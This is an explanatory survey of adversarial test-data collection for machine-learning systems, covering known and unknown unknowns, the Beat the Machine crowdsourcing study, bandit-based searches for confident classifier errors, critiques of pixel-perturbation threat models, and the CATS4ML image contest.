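# Adversarial Test-Data Collection: How Testers Look for Realistic Failures in Deployed Machine-Learning Systems

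## How collecting data to break a model differs from collecting data to build one

In adversarial test-data collection, testers deliberately gather inputs or situations on which a machine-learning system fails, to learn where it fails. They look for web pages that a filter misjudges, questions that a chatbot answers badly, or street scenes that a driverless car mishandles. They may work for the firm that made the system or have no tie to it. Collecting development data, which builders use to train, tune and routinely score a model, is a much larger activity.

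A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from examples instead of rules a programmer wrote. To make a filter for hate speech, a firm collects web pages, asks people to label each one as hateful or harmless, and runs a procedure that adjusts the model's internal numbers until its answers mostly match the labels. Those labelled pages are the training data. The finished model is a classifier, which means it sorts inputs into classes, and it can label pages that were not in the training data. It usually also gives a confidence score, which might be 0.98 for a page it places firmly in the hateful class and 0.55 for a page near the borderline.

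A model learns its confidence scores from the same training as its answers, and the scores can be badly wrong. Inputs that the model may get wrong and marks with low confidence are known unknowns, while inputs that it gets wrong with high confidence are unknown unknowns. A builder can find many known unknowns by sorting the model's answers by confidence and reading the low-scoring ones. Sorting doesn't help find unknown unknowns, because it groups them with the correct answers that also have high scores.

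A model can do well on its training examples merely by fitting their peculiarities, so builders hold some examples back. The textbook publisher Runestone Academy describes splitting 1,000 examples into 600 for training, 100 for a validation set that guides choices along the way, and 300 for a test set that gives the final grade. Google's *Datasets*, a lesson from a beginners' course, advises that a test set should be large enough for a statistically meaningful result, share no items with the training set, and represent the data that the model will meet in the real world. If the test items are a fair sample of what users will send, the share that the model gets wrong is an estimate of its failure rate in use.

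### Two ways of choosing test data

Adversarial testers deliberately drop that requirement. According to Google's developer guide *Adversarial Testing for Generative AI*, developers typically design the test set for a standard evaluation to mirror the distribution of data that the product will encounter. For an adversarial test, they select data that could draw a problematic output from the model. The user who sends such an input may mean no harm. Google distinguishes explicitly adversarial queries, which try to trick the model or plainly break a policy, from implicitly adversarial ones, which look innocent but touch on a sensitive subject such as health, money or religion. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar contrast between data that practitioners design to provoke failures and data that captures what people naturally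 do.

A tester's aim affects which inputs come to mind. *The Art of Software Testing* (Myers, Badgett and Sandler, 2012), a manual that Myers first published in 1979, defines testing as running a program "with the intent of finding errors", because people who set out to show that a program works tend, without noticing, to choose test data that is unlikely to make it fail. The book opens with an exercise in which readers write test cases for a program that reads three whole numbers and reports whether a triangle with those sides is scalene, isosceles or equilateral. Readers then score themselves on a checklist of 14 questions, including whether they thought of a zero, a negative number, or the sides 1, 2 and 3 (which make no triangle). Myers and colleagues write that, in their experience, highly qualified professional programmers average 7.8 out of 14. They report no study behind that number,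 but the items on the list are errors that have occurred in versions of the program.

Builders and testers also define success differently. A builder welcomes a test run without errors, but a tester's job is to find inputs that break the system. Myers and colleagues compare an error-free run to laboratory tests that find nothing wrong with a patient who feels ill, a result nobody would call a success. Payment can differ in the same way. A firm that buys development data commonly pays for each item labelled, regardless of how the model handles it. In *Beat the Machine* (2011), Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost instead paid members of the public a bonus for each web page that fooled a classifier, and the bonus grew with the classifier's confidence in its wrong answer. Such bonuses give testers a reason to report right answers as wrong, so someone else has to judge the answers.

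Who should be responsible for testing is less settled than the manuals suggest. Myers and colleagues say that programmers and organisations should avoid testing their own programs. A programmer who misunderstood the task will repeat the misunderstanding in the tests, and managers are responsible for a deadline and a budget that a thorough search for errors puts at risk. ISTQB's *CTFL Syllabus v4.0.1* (2024), the basic text of an international certification scheme for software testers, describes degrees of independence rather than requiring it. They range from the author of the work, through colleagues on the same team and testers elsewhere in the organisation, to outsiders. Independent testers tend to notice different kinds of failure from developers because their backgrounds and biases differ. But ISTQB warns that they can become isolated from the developers or be blamed for a late release,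 and that developers may stop feeling responsible for quality. Developers also know their own code and can find many of its defects quickly. ISTQB recommends combining several levels of independence for most projects.

*Responsible AI at Google Research* (Meier-Hellstern, 2023) describes a Google research team that builds tools for producing adversarial test data for generative AI, as well as a central repository of prompts from which new tests can start. The team also works with groups outside the company, because staff who write prompts to match company policies are less likely to think of harms that those policies overlook.

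The data is also used differently after it is collected. Training data has served its purpose once the model has learned from it. A test set is reused to compare versions of the model, but Google tells beginners that it becomes less reliable with use, because each time builders see a score and adjust the model, they fit their choices a little more closely to those particular items. Adversarial data becomes less useful sooner. It is first used to guide a repair, which may consist of training the model on the inputs that broke it. After that training, those inputs can show whether the old failure has returned, but they reveal little about failures nobody has found. ISTQB makes the same distinction for ordinary software, where repeated tests become less effective at finding new defects but remain useful for checking whether old ones have returned.

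The inputs that best expose a model's failures may not be good material for improving it. Attenberg and colleagues point out that tuning has long favored near misses, which lie close to the boundary between classes. Training on too many of a model's biggest mistakes can be catastrophic for learning, they note, much as a few outliers can pull a fitted line away from the other points. But they also mention boosting, a family of methods that benefits greatly from giving extra weight to a model's current errors. A builder who receives a collection of severe failures therefore learns something about the model but may still not know how to use them to improve it.

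### Where the practice comes from

The practice of collecting data to break a machine-learning model comes from several fields, including independent software testing and computer security. Software testers advise that someone other than a program's author should look for its errors. In computer security, companies hire "white hat" hackers to break into their own systems, and Attenberg and colleagues compare their paid workers to these hackers.

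The idea of a red team, a group that attacks or breaks its own side's system so that the weaknesses can be fixed, came from the military. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces it to *Kriegsspiel*, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, ran simulations for the US government in which red stood for the Soviet Union. (*When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) traces the colour only to the Soviet Union.) The National Security Agency applied the idea to the security of classified systems in the 1980s, and in the 1990s companies hired expert "tiger teams" to do much the same.

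Majumdar and colleagues complain that red teams were meant to question a plan before anyone carried it out, whereas AI companies mostly give them a finished model to attack. Adversarial test-data collection also happens after the model is built, because testers need a working system in which to find failures.

### Why an ordinary sample misses rare failures

A representative test set can be flawless and still tell a builder almost nothing about a rare failure. To see why, divide everything that users send to a system into conditions that do not overlap: pages in English, pages in Polish, pages whose text sits inside an image, and so on. Write $p(c)$ for the share of inputs that fall under condition $c$, and $f(c)$ for the share of those on which the system fails. Then

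$$\text{failure rate in use} = \sum_c p(c)\, f(c).$$

*Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) defines failure probability in terms of single inputs. Each possible input has a probability of occurring in operation and a score of 1 if the program fails on it or 0 if it does not. The failure probability is found by multiplying each input's probability by its score and adding the results. Grouping the inputs by condition gives the formula above.

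If a condition holds for 1 input in 2,000 and the system fails on 60% of those inputs, the condition adds 0.03 percentage points to the overall failure rate. If that rate is 5%, fixing the problem completely would lower it to 4.97%. A random test set of 5,000 items will contain, on average, about 2.5 such inputs and 1.5 failures on them, alongside about 250 other failures. About 22% of such test sets will contain no failure from this condition, and more than half will contain at most one, which anyone reading through the errors would take for an oddity. Yet a system that handles a million inputs a day will fail this way about 300 times a day.

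A tester who suspects the condition and gathers 100 inputs that meet it will see about 60 failures.

Finding a classifier's misses by random sampling takes even more work when the class that matters is rare. Attenberg and colleagues give the example of a firm that screens web pages for hate speech to keep advertisements from appearing next to it. Suppose that 0.1% of pages contain hate speech (the true share, they write, is lower) and that the classifier is right on 95% of the pages in each class. A random sample of 20,000 pages would contain 20 hateful ones, and the classifier would pass one of them as harmless. It would also flag about 1,000 of the 19,980 harmless pages. An inspector would therefore read about 20,000 pages, including about 1,000 false alarms, to find one missed page. (The paper prints "95% error rate", a slip for 95% accuracy. At a 95% error rate, the classifier would miss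 19 of the 20 hateful pages.) Skipping the flagged pages would hardly reduce the work, because the missed page is among the nearly 19,000 that the classifier passed.

A filter that passes one hateful page as harmless for every 20,000 pages it checks will pass 50,000 of them over a billion pages. These errors normally go unnoticed unless someone looks for them, because no one is likely to report them. Attenberg and colleagues contrast this with credit-card fraud, where the customer eventually complains about a charge and so reveals the error.

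To save effort, inspectors usually check the pages on which the model is least certain, since errors are most frequent there. This works, but it finds mainly known unknowns, which are errors in cases where the model's confidence was already low. The more inspectors concentrate on low scores, the less likely they are to see a page that the model passed with full confidence.

A larger random sample would help, but seldom enough. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) points out that language models often receive orders of magnitude more queries after release than during testing, so some failures will appear only at that larger scale, even if the test queries come from exactly the right distribution.

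### What a hit rate can and cannot show

The tester with 60 failures in 100 attempts has a hit rate of 60%, but the same condition produces a failure rate in use of 0.03%, which is 2,000 times smaller. The tester can't work out that factor from the 100 inputs, because it depends on how common the condition is in use, and the tester chose the inputs without regard to that. Frankl and colleagues state the general rule that when testers select inputs in any way other than by their frequency in operation, the probability of hitting a failure "bears no necessary relation" to the probability of failure in use. OpenAI researchers had this problem with their own chatbot. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) found that prompts selected because they had made earlier models misbehave predicted the direction of sizeable changes in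 misbehaviour only 54% of the time, compared with 92% for a representative sample of conversations.

Hunting for failures can make a program more reliable than testing it on a random sample of ordinary inputs. Frankl and colleagues compare the two approaches, which they call debug testing and operational testing. In their simplest model, a program fails on one group of inputs, and the first failure that a test exposes leads to a perfect repair. Each test input falls in that group with probability $q$ in operational testing and $d$ in debug testing. After $T$ tests, the expected failure probability that remains is $q(1-q)^T$ for operational testing and $q(1-d)^T$ for debug testing, so debug testing leaves the program more reliable on average whenever $d$ is greater than $q$. With $q$ at 0.0003, as in the example above, 1,000 operational tests have a 74% chance of missing the failure. With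 $d$ at only 0.01, 1,000 debug tests would be almost certain to find it. Debug testing still does better if each of its inputs costs ten times as much and the budget pays for only 100 of them.

The answer can reverse when a program has many groups of failing inputs. A tester hunting for failures might find 20, each under a condition that arises once in 10 million inputs. Repairing all 20 would lower the failure rate by at most 0.0002 percentage points, less than a hundredth of what the single condition in the earlier example contributes. Frankl and colleagues conclude that the method that finds the most failures may leave the program less reliable than the other method would, because the failures it finds are trivial. When a program already fails very rarely, however, sampling will hardly ever expose a failure, so hunting is the only hope of improving the program further, although it cannot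 show how reliable the program has become.

Two of their assumptions need care when the program is a learned model. They assume that a repair removes one group of failures and introduces no others, but retraining a model can change its answers on any input. They also measure a failure's importance only by its frequency, and acknowledge that this leaves out its consequences. For a firm that promises advertisers a clean setting, showing a well-known brand beside one vile page may do more damage than wrongly flagging thousands of harmless pages. A rare failure can therefore be worth searching for because of the harm it would cause, but someone has to argue that the harm justifies the search.

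### Three questions about any failure

A pile of broken inputs is therefore hard to interpret by itself. Three questions help to sort it.

A failure is realistic if users or real attackers are likely to produce the conditions that cause it, and contrived if those conditions hardly arise outside the test. A rare condition can still be realistic, since a busy system will regularly meet one that holds for 1 input in 2,000. The best evidence that a condition occurs in use is a count from real traffic, but outsiders seldom have one, and Frankl and colleagues note that even a crude picture of how people use a program takes considerable effort to obtain. A weaker safeguard is to make test inputs resemble real ones. Google advises developers to start from examples as similar as possible to what the system would meet in production, and to include uses that are uncommon but still possible. Attackers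 make it harder to judge which conditions are likely, because a trick that nobody used last year can become common once it works.

A model's error is informative mainly when a competent person would have got the answer right. If a photograph is so dark that no one can tell what is in it, a wrong label reveals little about the model. Google describes adversarial queries as ones that might cause errors "readily apparent to humans, but difficult for machines to recognize", and Attenberg and colleagues assume for simplicity that nobody would dispute the truth once they knew it. That assumption is weaker for some tasks. Google warns that people of different backgrounds can label the same remark differently, so a "failure" may be only a disagreement between the tester and somebody else. Myers and colleagues recommend writing down the expected output before running a test, because people otherwise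 tend to see the result they want. They had in mind programmers who hope the program is right, but the advice also applies to testers who earn a bonus for finding failures and so hope the model is wrong.

A failure may be isolated or part of a failure mode, which is a recurring kind of failure with a condition that someone can describe. According to ISTQB, defects in ordinary software cluster in a few places, so one failure is a reason to look nearby for more. For similar reasons, Google has its developers sort the outputs of an adversarial test into failure modes. Where one pattern ends and the next begins is partly a matter of judgement, but a tester can check a proposed pattern by collecting new inputs that fit the description and seeing whether they fail too. For example, Attenberg and colleagues mention pages that express hatred of dwarves as a real but very rare kind of hate speech.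 If a filter passes one such page, that could be an accident of wording. If a tester finds 20 more and the filter passes 15 of them, the failure rate for such pages is about 75%, and the builder can then search a sample of ordinary pages to find out how common they are.

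## Paying people to find web pages that a classifier gets wrong

Beat the Machine grew out of online advertising. An airline doesn't want its advertisement beside a story about a plane crash, and a fast-food chain doesn't want its advertisement on a page about obesity. In the talk *Crowdsourcing using Mechanical Turk*, Ipeirotis (2011) explained that such advertisers could need a new classifier within days. His group, whose work the ad-screening firm AdSafe Media supported, therefore bought labels on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace where people do small tasks for small payments. He reported that workers there rated 2,500 sites an hour for $12, while a student intern rated 200 an hour for $15.

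Cheap labels don't help much when almost every page is harmless. Attenberg and Provost (2009), in *Toward optimal allocation of human resources for active learning*, had already compared ways of using human effort on classes as rare as hate speech, and the group went on to pay workers to search the web for examples. This worked at first, but the pay gave workers no incentive to look further, so the new pages began to resemble the old ones and the classifier stopped improving. Its test scores were still excellent because the group used cross-validation, in which each portion of the collected pages serves in turn as the test set. Any kind of page that no worker had submitted was therefore missing from both the training data and the test data.

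### Why active learning misses confident errors

Active learning is a standard way to spend a small labelling budget. A builder trains a model on a few labelled examples, runs it on a large pool of unlabelled ones, pays people to label those on which the model is least certain, retrains it, and repeats the cycle. Some versions pick items close to the boundary between classes, and others train several models and pick the items on which they disagree. Attenberg and colleagues argue that most of these strategies amount to labelling known unknowns.

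*Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) illustrates how active learning can miss confident errors. In its example, a model learns to tell cats from dogs using photographs of black dogs and of white and brown cats. Colour alone separates the two classes, so the model may ignore noses and whiskers and label a white dog as a cat with high confidence. Active learning would send people the photographs with ambiguous colouring to label, but not the white dog, so the model would be just as sure of its mistake after retraining.

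Such errors can also occur without a gap in the training data. Provost (2017), in *So You've Built a Machine Learning Model… Now What?*, lists two other causes, biased labels and the tendency of learning methods to favour the larger groups in the data. A kind of page can therefore be in the training set and still have too little influence on the model.

### How the researchers changed the task

In the first version of Beat the Machine, workers on Mechanical Turk submitted the addresses of pages that they expected the classifier to get wrong. They earned 1 cent for every five addresses and a bonus of up to 50 cents for each page that the classifier misclassified. Trusted judges read each page, and the worker earned the bonus if the judges' label differed from the classifier's. To make collusion harder, the researchers recruited the judges outside Mechanical Turk. They used freelancers from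 the online marketplace oDesk for the automated system and student interns for the experiment.

Judging took from a few minutes to a few hours, and until it was done, a worker couldn't tell whether an idea was worth pursuing. The researchers therefore had the classifier label each page immediately, so the worker could decide whether to submit it as an error. A submission earned provisional points, which were converted to cash once a judge confirmed the mistake.

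With quick feedback, workers soon learned that the easiest way to earn was to submit harmless pages that the classifier flagged as hateful. Harmless pages vastly outnumber hateful ones, so these mistakes were much easier to find than hateful pages that the classifier passed, which were what the researchers mainly wanted. Other workers cheated by submitting random addresses and claiming every time that the classifier was wrong.

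Splitting the work into two tasks dealt with much of this. One task asked for offensive pages that the classifier passed as harmless, and the other for harmless pages that it flagged. In the first task, the software could immediately reject any page that the classifier clearly marked as offensive, whatever the worker said about it, because the classifier had not passed it as harmless. A worker could still submit a harmless page and call it offensive, so the judges were still needed.

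The last change tied the bonus to the classifier's confidence. Workers earned 1,000 points, worth the full 50 cents, for a page that the classifier got wrong with nearly 100% confidence, and proportionally less for one that it got wrong with 75% confidence. They also received a small bonus for pages that it classified correctly but with low confidence, such as a hateful page that it rated only 60% likely to be hateful.

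The gap between the rewards later widened. Provost, citing the longer 2015 journal version of the study, says workers were paid $1 for beating the machine and a tenth of a cent for a page that the machine "already knows". Ipeirotis describes a different refinement, prompted by workers who found one weakness in the classifier and kept exploiting it, for example with pornography in several languages. His scheme gives the highest reward for confident errors that the researchers could not have predicted, and a medium reward for confident errors of a kind they had learned to expect.

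### What the workers found

Since a random sample of 20,000 pages might contain only one hateful page that the classifier missed, the researchers compared their workers with a stronger method. They divided the range of confidence scores into equal intervals and drew the same number of pages at random from each. This stratified sample contains far more uncertain pages than ordinary traffic, and so more errors. People inspecting it found that the adult-content classifier got 16% of the pages wrong, compared with more than 25% of the pages submitted to Beat the Machine. For hate speech, the figures were 9% and 27%.

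These percentages reflect different amounts of effort, because an inspector reads every page in the sample, but a Beat the Machine worker could see the classifier's answer first and drop a page that it got right. The 27% is therefore a share of submissions and leaves out the searching that came before them. Attenberg and colleagues also don't state how many pages the percentages are based on, so it is hard to tell how much of the smaller gap, the one for adult content, could be due to chance.

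Beat the Machine also did not clearly make errors cheaper to find. At the speed and wage that Ipeirotis gives for interns rating adult sites, reading one page costs 7.5 cents. An error found by stratified sampling would then cost about 83 cents for hate speech and 47 cents for adult content. With Beat the Machine, each error would cost about 28 or 30 cents in reading, plus a bonus of up to 50 cents for the worker. This rough estimate assumes one reader per page, but it suggests that the method has to be justified by the kind of error it finds rather than by its cost.

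In a quarter of the errors that workers found, the classifier had labeled an offensive page harmless with 100% confidence, whereas it was only narrowly wrong in most of the errors in the stratified sample.

### Whether the errors formed patterns

The researchers also wanted to know whether the workers had found isolated errors or consistent failure modes. They took the pages the classifier had got wrong, both the offensive ones it passed and the harmless ones it flagged, and trained a new model to tell the two groups apart. The new model did well on pages held back from its training, whereas it would have done badly if the errors had nothing in common. It also did better than a model trained in the same way on pages from the stratified sample. Each model did poorly on the other's pages, which suggests that the two methods had found different kinds of errors.

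Some of this consistency may have come from the workers' habits. A worker who discovers that the classifier misses pornography in another language will submit more of it, and those pages will resemble one another. They would still reveal a real failure, but a model can learn to recognise the few kinds of page that workers submitted repeatedly without anyone knowing how many other failures the workers never found.

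Ipeirotis reports that his group could not immediately use the patterns to improve the classifier, because adding the errors to the existing classifier made it worse overall. The group could still predict where the classifier was likely to be wrong, so a firm can have a person check those pages.

### Whether the pages mattered in live traffic

The submitted pages were already on the web, so they are better evidence of a realistic failure than text that a tester makes up. Yet a page can exist without anyone visiting it or any advertiser buying space on it. The study does not show how often pages like these turned up among those that a working filter had to judge, and this cannot be worked out from the workers' hit rate. Ipeirotis listed measuring it as work in progress. He planned to use each error as a search query for similar pages on the web, and then to pay more for the kinds that proved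 common. The 2011 paper does not report that measurement, and it notes that the tested models were not necessarily ones that any company used in production.

The advertising-research firm Adalytics, in *“AI” brand safety technology*, found advertisements from large brands on obviously unsuitable pages, with titles such as "Decapitation" and "Zoophilia". Many of the advertisements contained code from DoubleVerify or Integral Ad Science, two companies that sell page screening. The code doesn't show how the vendor's classifier rated the page or what the advertiser asked the vendor to block, so these cases don't establish that a classifier made an error or how often classifiers fail.

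Errors are also less clear-cut than the experiment assumed. Ipeirotis used AdSafe's chief executive as his example of a biased labeller. In his figures, the executive rated 80% of general-audience sites "parental guidance" and every "parental guidance" site "restricted". If the executive had judged the submissions, workers would have won bonuses for many pages that other judges would have called harmless.

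The idea spread beyond advertising. Google Research's *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning* announced CATS4ML, a public contest that asked people for examples on which models are confident and wrong. In an interview with the NYU Center for Data Science, Ipeirotis described using the method on a system that detects misconduct in financial institutions. Independent analysts thought up kinds of misconduct that nobody had yet caught. Such cases are harder to call realistic than an existing web page, because someone has to judge whether anyone would attempt them.

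### Letting a program choose where to look

Beat the Machine left the search entirely to people, whereas Lakkaraju and colleagues used a program to choose which inputs a person should check. They began with inputs that the model had confidently put in one class, and they chose a class where false positives have serious consequences. The program sorted these inputs into groups with similar features and confidence scores, and gave each group a short description. It then picked a group and drew an input from it at random, and a person gave its true label.

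Choosing the next group is a version of the multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who faces several slot machines with unknown payouts and has to divide the coins between the best machine so far and those not yet tried enough. Here each group is a machine, and a confident error is a payout of 1, less a fraction of the cost of checking the item. After trying every group once, the program chooses the group $i$ with the highest value of

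$$\bar{u}_i + \sqrt{\frac{2\log N}{n_i}},$$

where $\bar{u}_i$ is the group's average payout, $n_i$ is the number of items checked in it, and $N$ is the total for all groups. The second term is large for groups that the program has hardly explored. Checked items leave the pool, so all three quantities give older results less weight. A result from when a group had 100 unchecked items counts half as much once 50 remain.

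In one experiment, the researchers trained a model on black dogs and on cats of other colours. The program repeatedly chose images from groups of white chihuahuas and brown dogs, which the model misclassified as cats, and chose less often from a group of white cats. It did better than checking images at random or checking those with the least certain predictions first.

But the researchers had created this gap themselves by removing those dogs from the training data. They also removed groups of examples from two of their three text collections, and for the third they trained the model on electronics reviews and tested it on book reviews. Removing whole groups suits a program that assumes errors come in groups. The program can also search only the examples in its pool, whereas a worker with a search engine can find a kind of page that nobody had collected. Finally, the experiments used a much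 weaker standard for unknown unknowns, counting any error made with more than 65% confidence, while a quarter of the Beat the Machine errors were made with full confidence.

Bansal and Weld (2018), in *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns*, showed that such a program can behave like the workers who kept probing one hole. When they rebuilt the cat-and-dog test, this time leaving black cats out of the training data, most of the first five errors from the best possible bandit strategy were striped tabby cats near a cage. A near-copy of an earlier error earned the program as much as an entirely new kind. A freak error likewise earned as much as one in a region full of inputs. Bansal and Weld proposed to score the whole set of discovered errors, $S$, by how well it covers the pool:

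$$U = \sum_x c(x)\,\max_{s \in S} \mathrm{sim}(x,s).$$

The sum runs over every input $x$ in the pool, $c(x)$ is the model's confidence on that input, and $\mathrm{sim}(x,s)$ falls from 1 towards 0 as $x$ and the error $s$ become less alike. An error very similar to a known one adds almost nothing to the score, and one similar to many inputs in the pool adds a lot.

This makes the search account for frequency, which the pay in Beat the Machine did not. It helps only as far as the pool resembles the data the system will receive in use. On the new score, Bansal and Weld's program did 24% to 46% better than the earlier one across four datasets, but this gain is less impressive because the earlier program was designed for a different goal. Even simply checking the items the classifier was least confident about beat the earlier program on this score.

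### Editing inputs and repairing the model

*Contradict the Machine* (Vandenhof and Law, 2019) brought people back into the search. Its program first learns short rules that approximate the model's confident predictions. For film reviews, a rule might be that a text containing "best" but not "bad" is positive. A worker then sees a review that fits the rule and that the model confidently labels positive. If the review is actually negative, the worker has found an error. If it is positive, the worker tries to rewrite it as a negative review that still fits the rule, such as "The best thing about this film is that it ends."

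The researchers scored each method by the number of confident errors it found, minus the cost of the workers' actions. Their method scored 67.5% higher than that of Lakkaraju and colleagues on film reviews, 32.1% higher on food reviews and 68.5% higher on text messages. The researchers had again deleted part of the training data to create holes. Choosing the rules with a bandit algorithm worked about as well as choosing them at random. The rules helped a great deal on food reviews and text messages, but not on film reviews, where they described the model's behaviour poorly.

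Rewriting gives the tester more control than searching, but the examples are somewhat less realistic. Workers in Beat the Machine looked for pages that were already on the web, whereas a rewritten review is produced only for the task. Even if the review sounds natural, the tester still needs evidence that people write such reviews.

The same difficulty affects *Illuminating Blind Spots of Language Models with Targeted Agent-in-the-Loop Synthetic Data* (Lippmann, Spaan and Yang, 2025), which describes an attempt to repair language models that classify text. The researchers showed people, or another language model, inputs that the classifier had confidently got wrong. In one case, the classifier rated a gloomy message positive with 94% confidence after "dejected" replaced "sad". The people or the model described what might have caused the error, guessed at related weaknesses, and wrote new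 training examples to match. The classifiers were BERT and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, and the other language model was GPT-3.5 Turbo. All three are far behind the models of 2026.

Ipeirotis's group had failed to use the errors it found without harming the classifier, but Lippmann and colleagues kept accuracy within about one percentage point of the original. According to their results section, confident errors fell by 21.68% on average with examples written by people and by 23.43% with examples written by the language model, though their introduction gives 15.78% and 22.37%. The 168 human participants cost $1,072 and the language model cost $46.

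The results behind these averages differed widely between tasks. When BERT was tested on whether two sentences meant the same thing, examples written by people cut its confident errors from 952 to 418 in one test, while those written by the language model cut them only to 851. One participant noticed that changing "June 15" to "John 15" had turned a date into a reference to a Bible verse, which the language model missed. But several participants misunderstood a task about whether a sentence answers a question, and in one test with their examples, BERT's confident errors rose from 1,923 to 2,028.

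All these counts come from text that software altered by swapping words or characters until the classifier failed. The researchers read 100 of the altered texts and found that the correct label had not changed in any of them. They did not measure how often people write sentences like these.

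## Public contests for untampered images and innocent prompts

Computer-vision researchers have long used software that alters an input until a classifier fails. It starts with a photograph that the classifier labels correctly and slightly changes the pixels in whatever direction makes a wrong answer more likely. People usually can't see the difference, but the classifier may now label a cat as a dog. These errors are startling and easy to produce, and dozens of papers have proposed defences against them for security reasons. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) objected that hardly any real attacker would work this way.

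Nearly all the defence papers they surveyed follow the same rules. The attacker receives an image at random from a data set. The computer stores it as a list of numbers, $x$, and its correct label is $y$. The attacker then looks for the change $\delta$ that does the most damage within a size limit:

$$\delta_{\text{adv}} = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon} L(x+\delta,\, y).$$

Here $L$ is the loss, which grows as the classifier's answer moves away from the correct label. The norm $\|\delta\|_p$ measures the size of the change, and $\epsilon$ is the largest size allowed. In one common version, no pixel value may change by more than $\epsilon$.

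These rules are popular partly because software can mark thousands of attempts without the human judges that Beat the Machine needed. A small enough change can't turn a cat into a dog, so the altered image keeps its old label. But the size limit is a poor guide to what people notice. For most images, shifting the whole picture sideways by one pixel counts as a large change, even though it looks subtle.

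### Whether attackers need invisible changes

Gilmer and colleagues sorted attackers by what they are free to submit. Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match must get past software that recognises the broadcast, but the picture only has to stay watchable. Pirates crop the picture or film a television screen, and viewers tolerate the result. A spammer must deliver an advertisement but can compose the image from scratch. A thief who wants to unlock a stolen phone by face recognition can show the camera anything. The researchers looked for a real product or service whose attacker would need to make an undetectable change to an image someone else had chosen, and found no compelling case.

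"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" especially criticizes the most popular example, in which an attacker subtly alters a stop sign so that a self-driving car misreads it. An attacker who wants to cause a crash can knock the sign over or put a bag over it, which takes no knowledge of machine learning. Wind also blows signs over, and shops sell T-shirts printed with road signs, so the car's designers have to plan for missing and misleading signs whether or not anyone attacks.

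Many of the defences designed for the wrong attacker made classifiers worse on ordinary images, which helps an attacker who simply submits ordinary images until one fails. Gilmer and colleagues illustrate this kind of attack with Not Hotdog, a phone app that sorts photographs into hot dogs and everything else. Twitter users with no apparent expertise fooled it with a granola bar, a traffic cone and a dachshund in a hot-dog costume. The researchers also tested the best defence at the time for a classifier of handwritten digits. It withstood small changes, but it failed on every image when they altered the background freely and left the digit readable. When they drew a line across the image at a random angle, they needed a median of six tries to find an error.

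Five years later, Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, examined the attacks that people cite as real. They started from a public list kept by the research organisation MITRE, removed cases that relied on human effort alone, and added well-known papers that claim to be practical, which left eight cases. Three were academic demonstrations: copying a translation service, hiding from face recognition with a sticker on a hat, and fooling a voice-verification system. In three others, outsiders found a weakness and disclosed it to the company. One of the remaining two was Google's complaint that Microsoft's Bing had copied its search results. The other was a fraud in China in which thieves used stolen photographs and deepfakes to pass a government face-recognition check and obtained $77 million.

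None of the eight cases involved a criminal getting an imperceptibly altered photograph past a classifier. The hat comes closest, but Raff and colleagues point out that a conspicuous sticker shows onlookers that the wearer has something to hide. A survey of known cases can't rule out undetected attacks, and invisible changes are meant to escape detection.

Raff and colleagues also estimate when hardening a model against such attacks is worth the loss of accuracy. Suppose that an ordinary error and a successful attack do equal harm, and that every attack on an unhardened model succeeds. If that model has accuracy $A$ and a share $p$ of its inputs are attacks, hardening is worthwhile only if it lowers accuracy by less than $Ap$. With 95% accuracy and 1% attacks, the hardened model must be right more than 94.05% of the time. This threshold changes if a successful attack does far more harm than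 an ordinary error, as it may for a bank.

### What altered images are still good for

The usual reply is that altered images show what a model relies on, whether or not anyone attacks with them. If a change too faint to see can flip the label, the classifier must be using something in the image that people don't use. Raff and colleagues describe such features as correlations that help with ordinary images but break easily. They think learning what models rely on is a good reason to continue the research even if no real attack ever occurs. Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote the 2018 paper, added a note to it defending work on small changes as basic research that may later matter for security.

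Evidence also suggests that errors on artificially altered images are related to more natural errors. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Gilmer, 2019) argues that classifiers' errors on deliberately altered images and on images with random noise come from the same underlying weakness. If so, making a model more resistant to either kind of change should also make it more resistant to the other.

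This reply is convincing about how a classifier works, but it doesn't help a builder learn which failures users will encounter. To find those failures, testers need images that weren't made to fool a classifier.

### CATS4ML: searching a public photo collection

When Google Research announced the CATS4ML (Crowdsourcing Adverse Test Sets for Machine Learning) contest, it similarly argued that manipulated images reveal what a deliberate attacker could exploit, while real ones better show how a model fails from day to day. The contest therefore accepted only unaltered photographs from Open Images, a public collection of about 9 million pictures. Software had assigned most of its labels, and people had checked only a small portion of them.

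*CATS4ML*, a slide deck for contestants by Aroyo, Paritosh and colleagues (2021), explains the procedure. The organisers selected 1.3 million images and 24 labels, including "muffin", "lipstick", "nurse" and "Thanksgiving". A contestant could search the collection's online viewer for "muffin" and pick out results that showed no muffin. The contestant then uploaded a list of image-label pairs and waited for the leaderboard to update. A pair scored if human raters disagreed with the average score of several models. One photograph could score twice. If the models took a bagel for a doughnut, the photograph counted as a false positive for "doughnut" and a false negative for "bagel".

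Contestants had less information than the workers in Beat the Machine, who saw the classifier's answer immediately. The labels in the viewer gave contestants some clues to false positives, but they had to guess what kinds of muffin the models would miss.

Only ten people entered, but they were productive. Paritosh (2021), in *Adversarial Test Set for Image Classification*, describes 13,000 submissions and a test set based on them. Parrish, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Is a picture of a bird a bird?*, give a fuller count: more than 14,000 submitted pairs, of which 13,683 were valid and 10,668 remained after the removal of duplicates. (They list 23 labels, one fewer than the announcement.)

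Nineteen raters from the United States, India and Canada judged each pair. Another 14 judged each of the 8,326 pairs where a model had disagreed with the majority or the raters had disagreed among themselves. The researchers treated an answer as clear if at least 66% of the raters gave it, which left 6,564 pairs. They compared those answers with the output of six image classifiers built between 2015 and 2022. Of the clear pairs, 72.8% fooled at least one model and 10.8% fooled all six.

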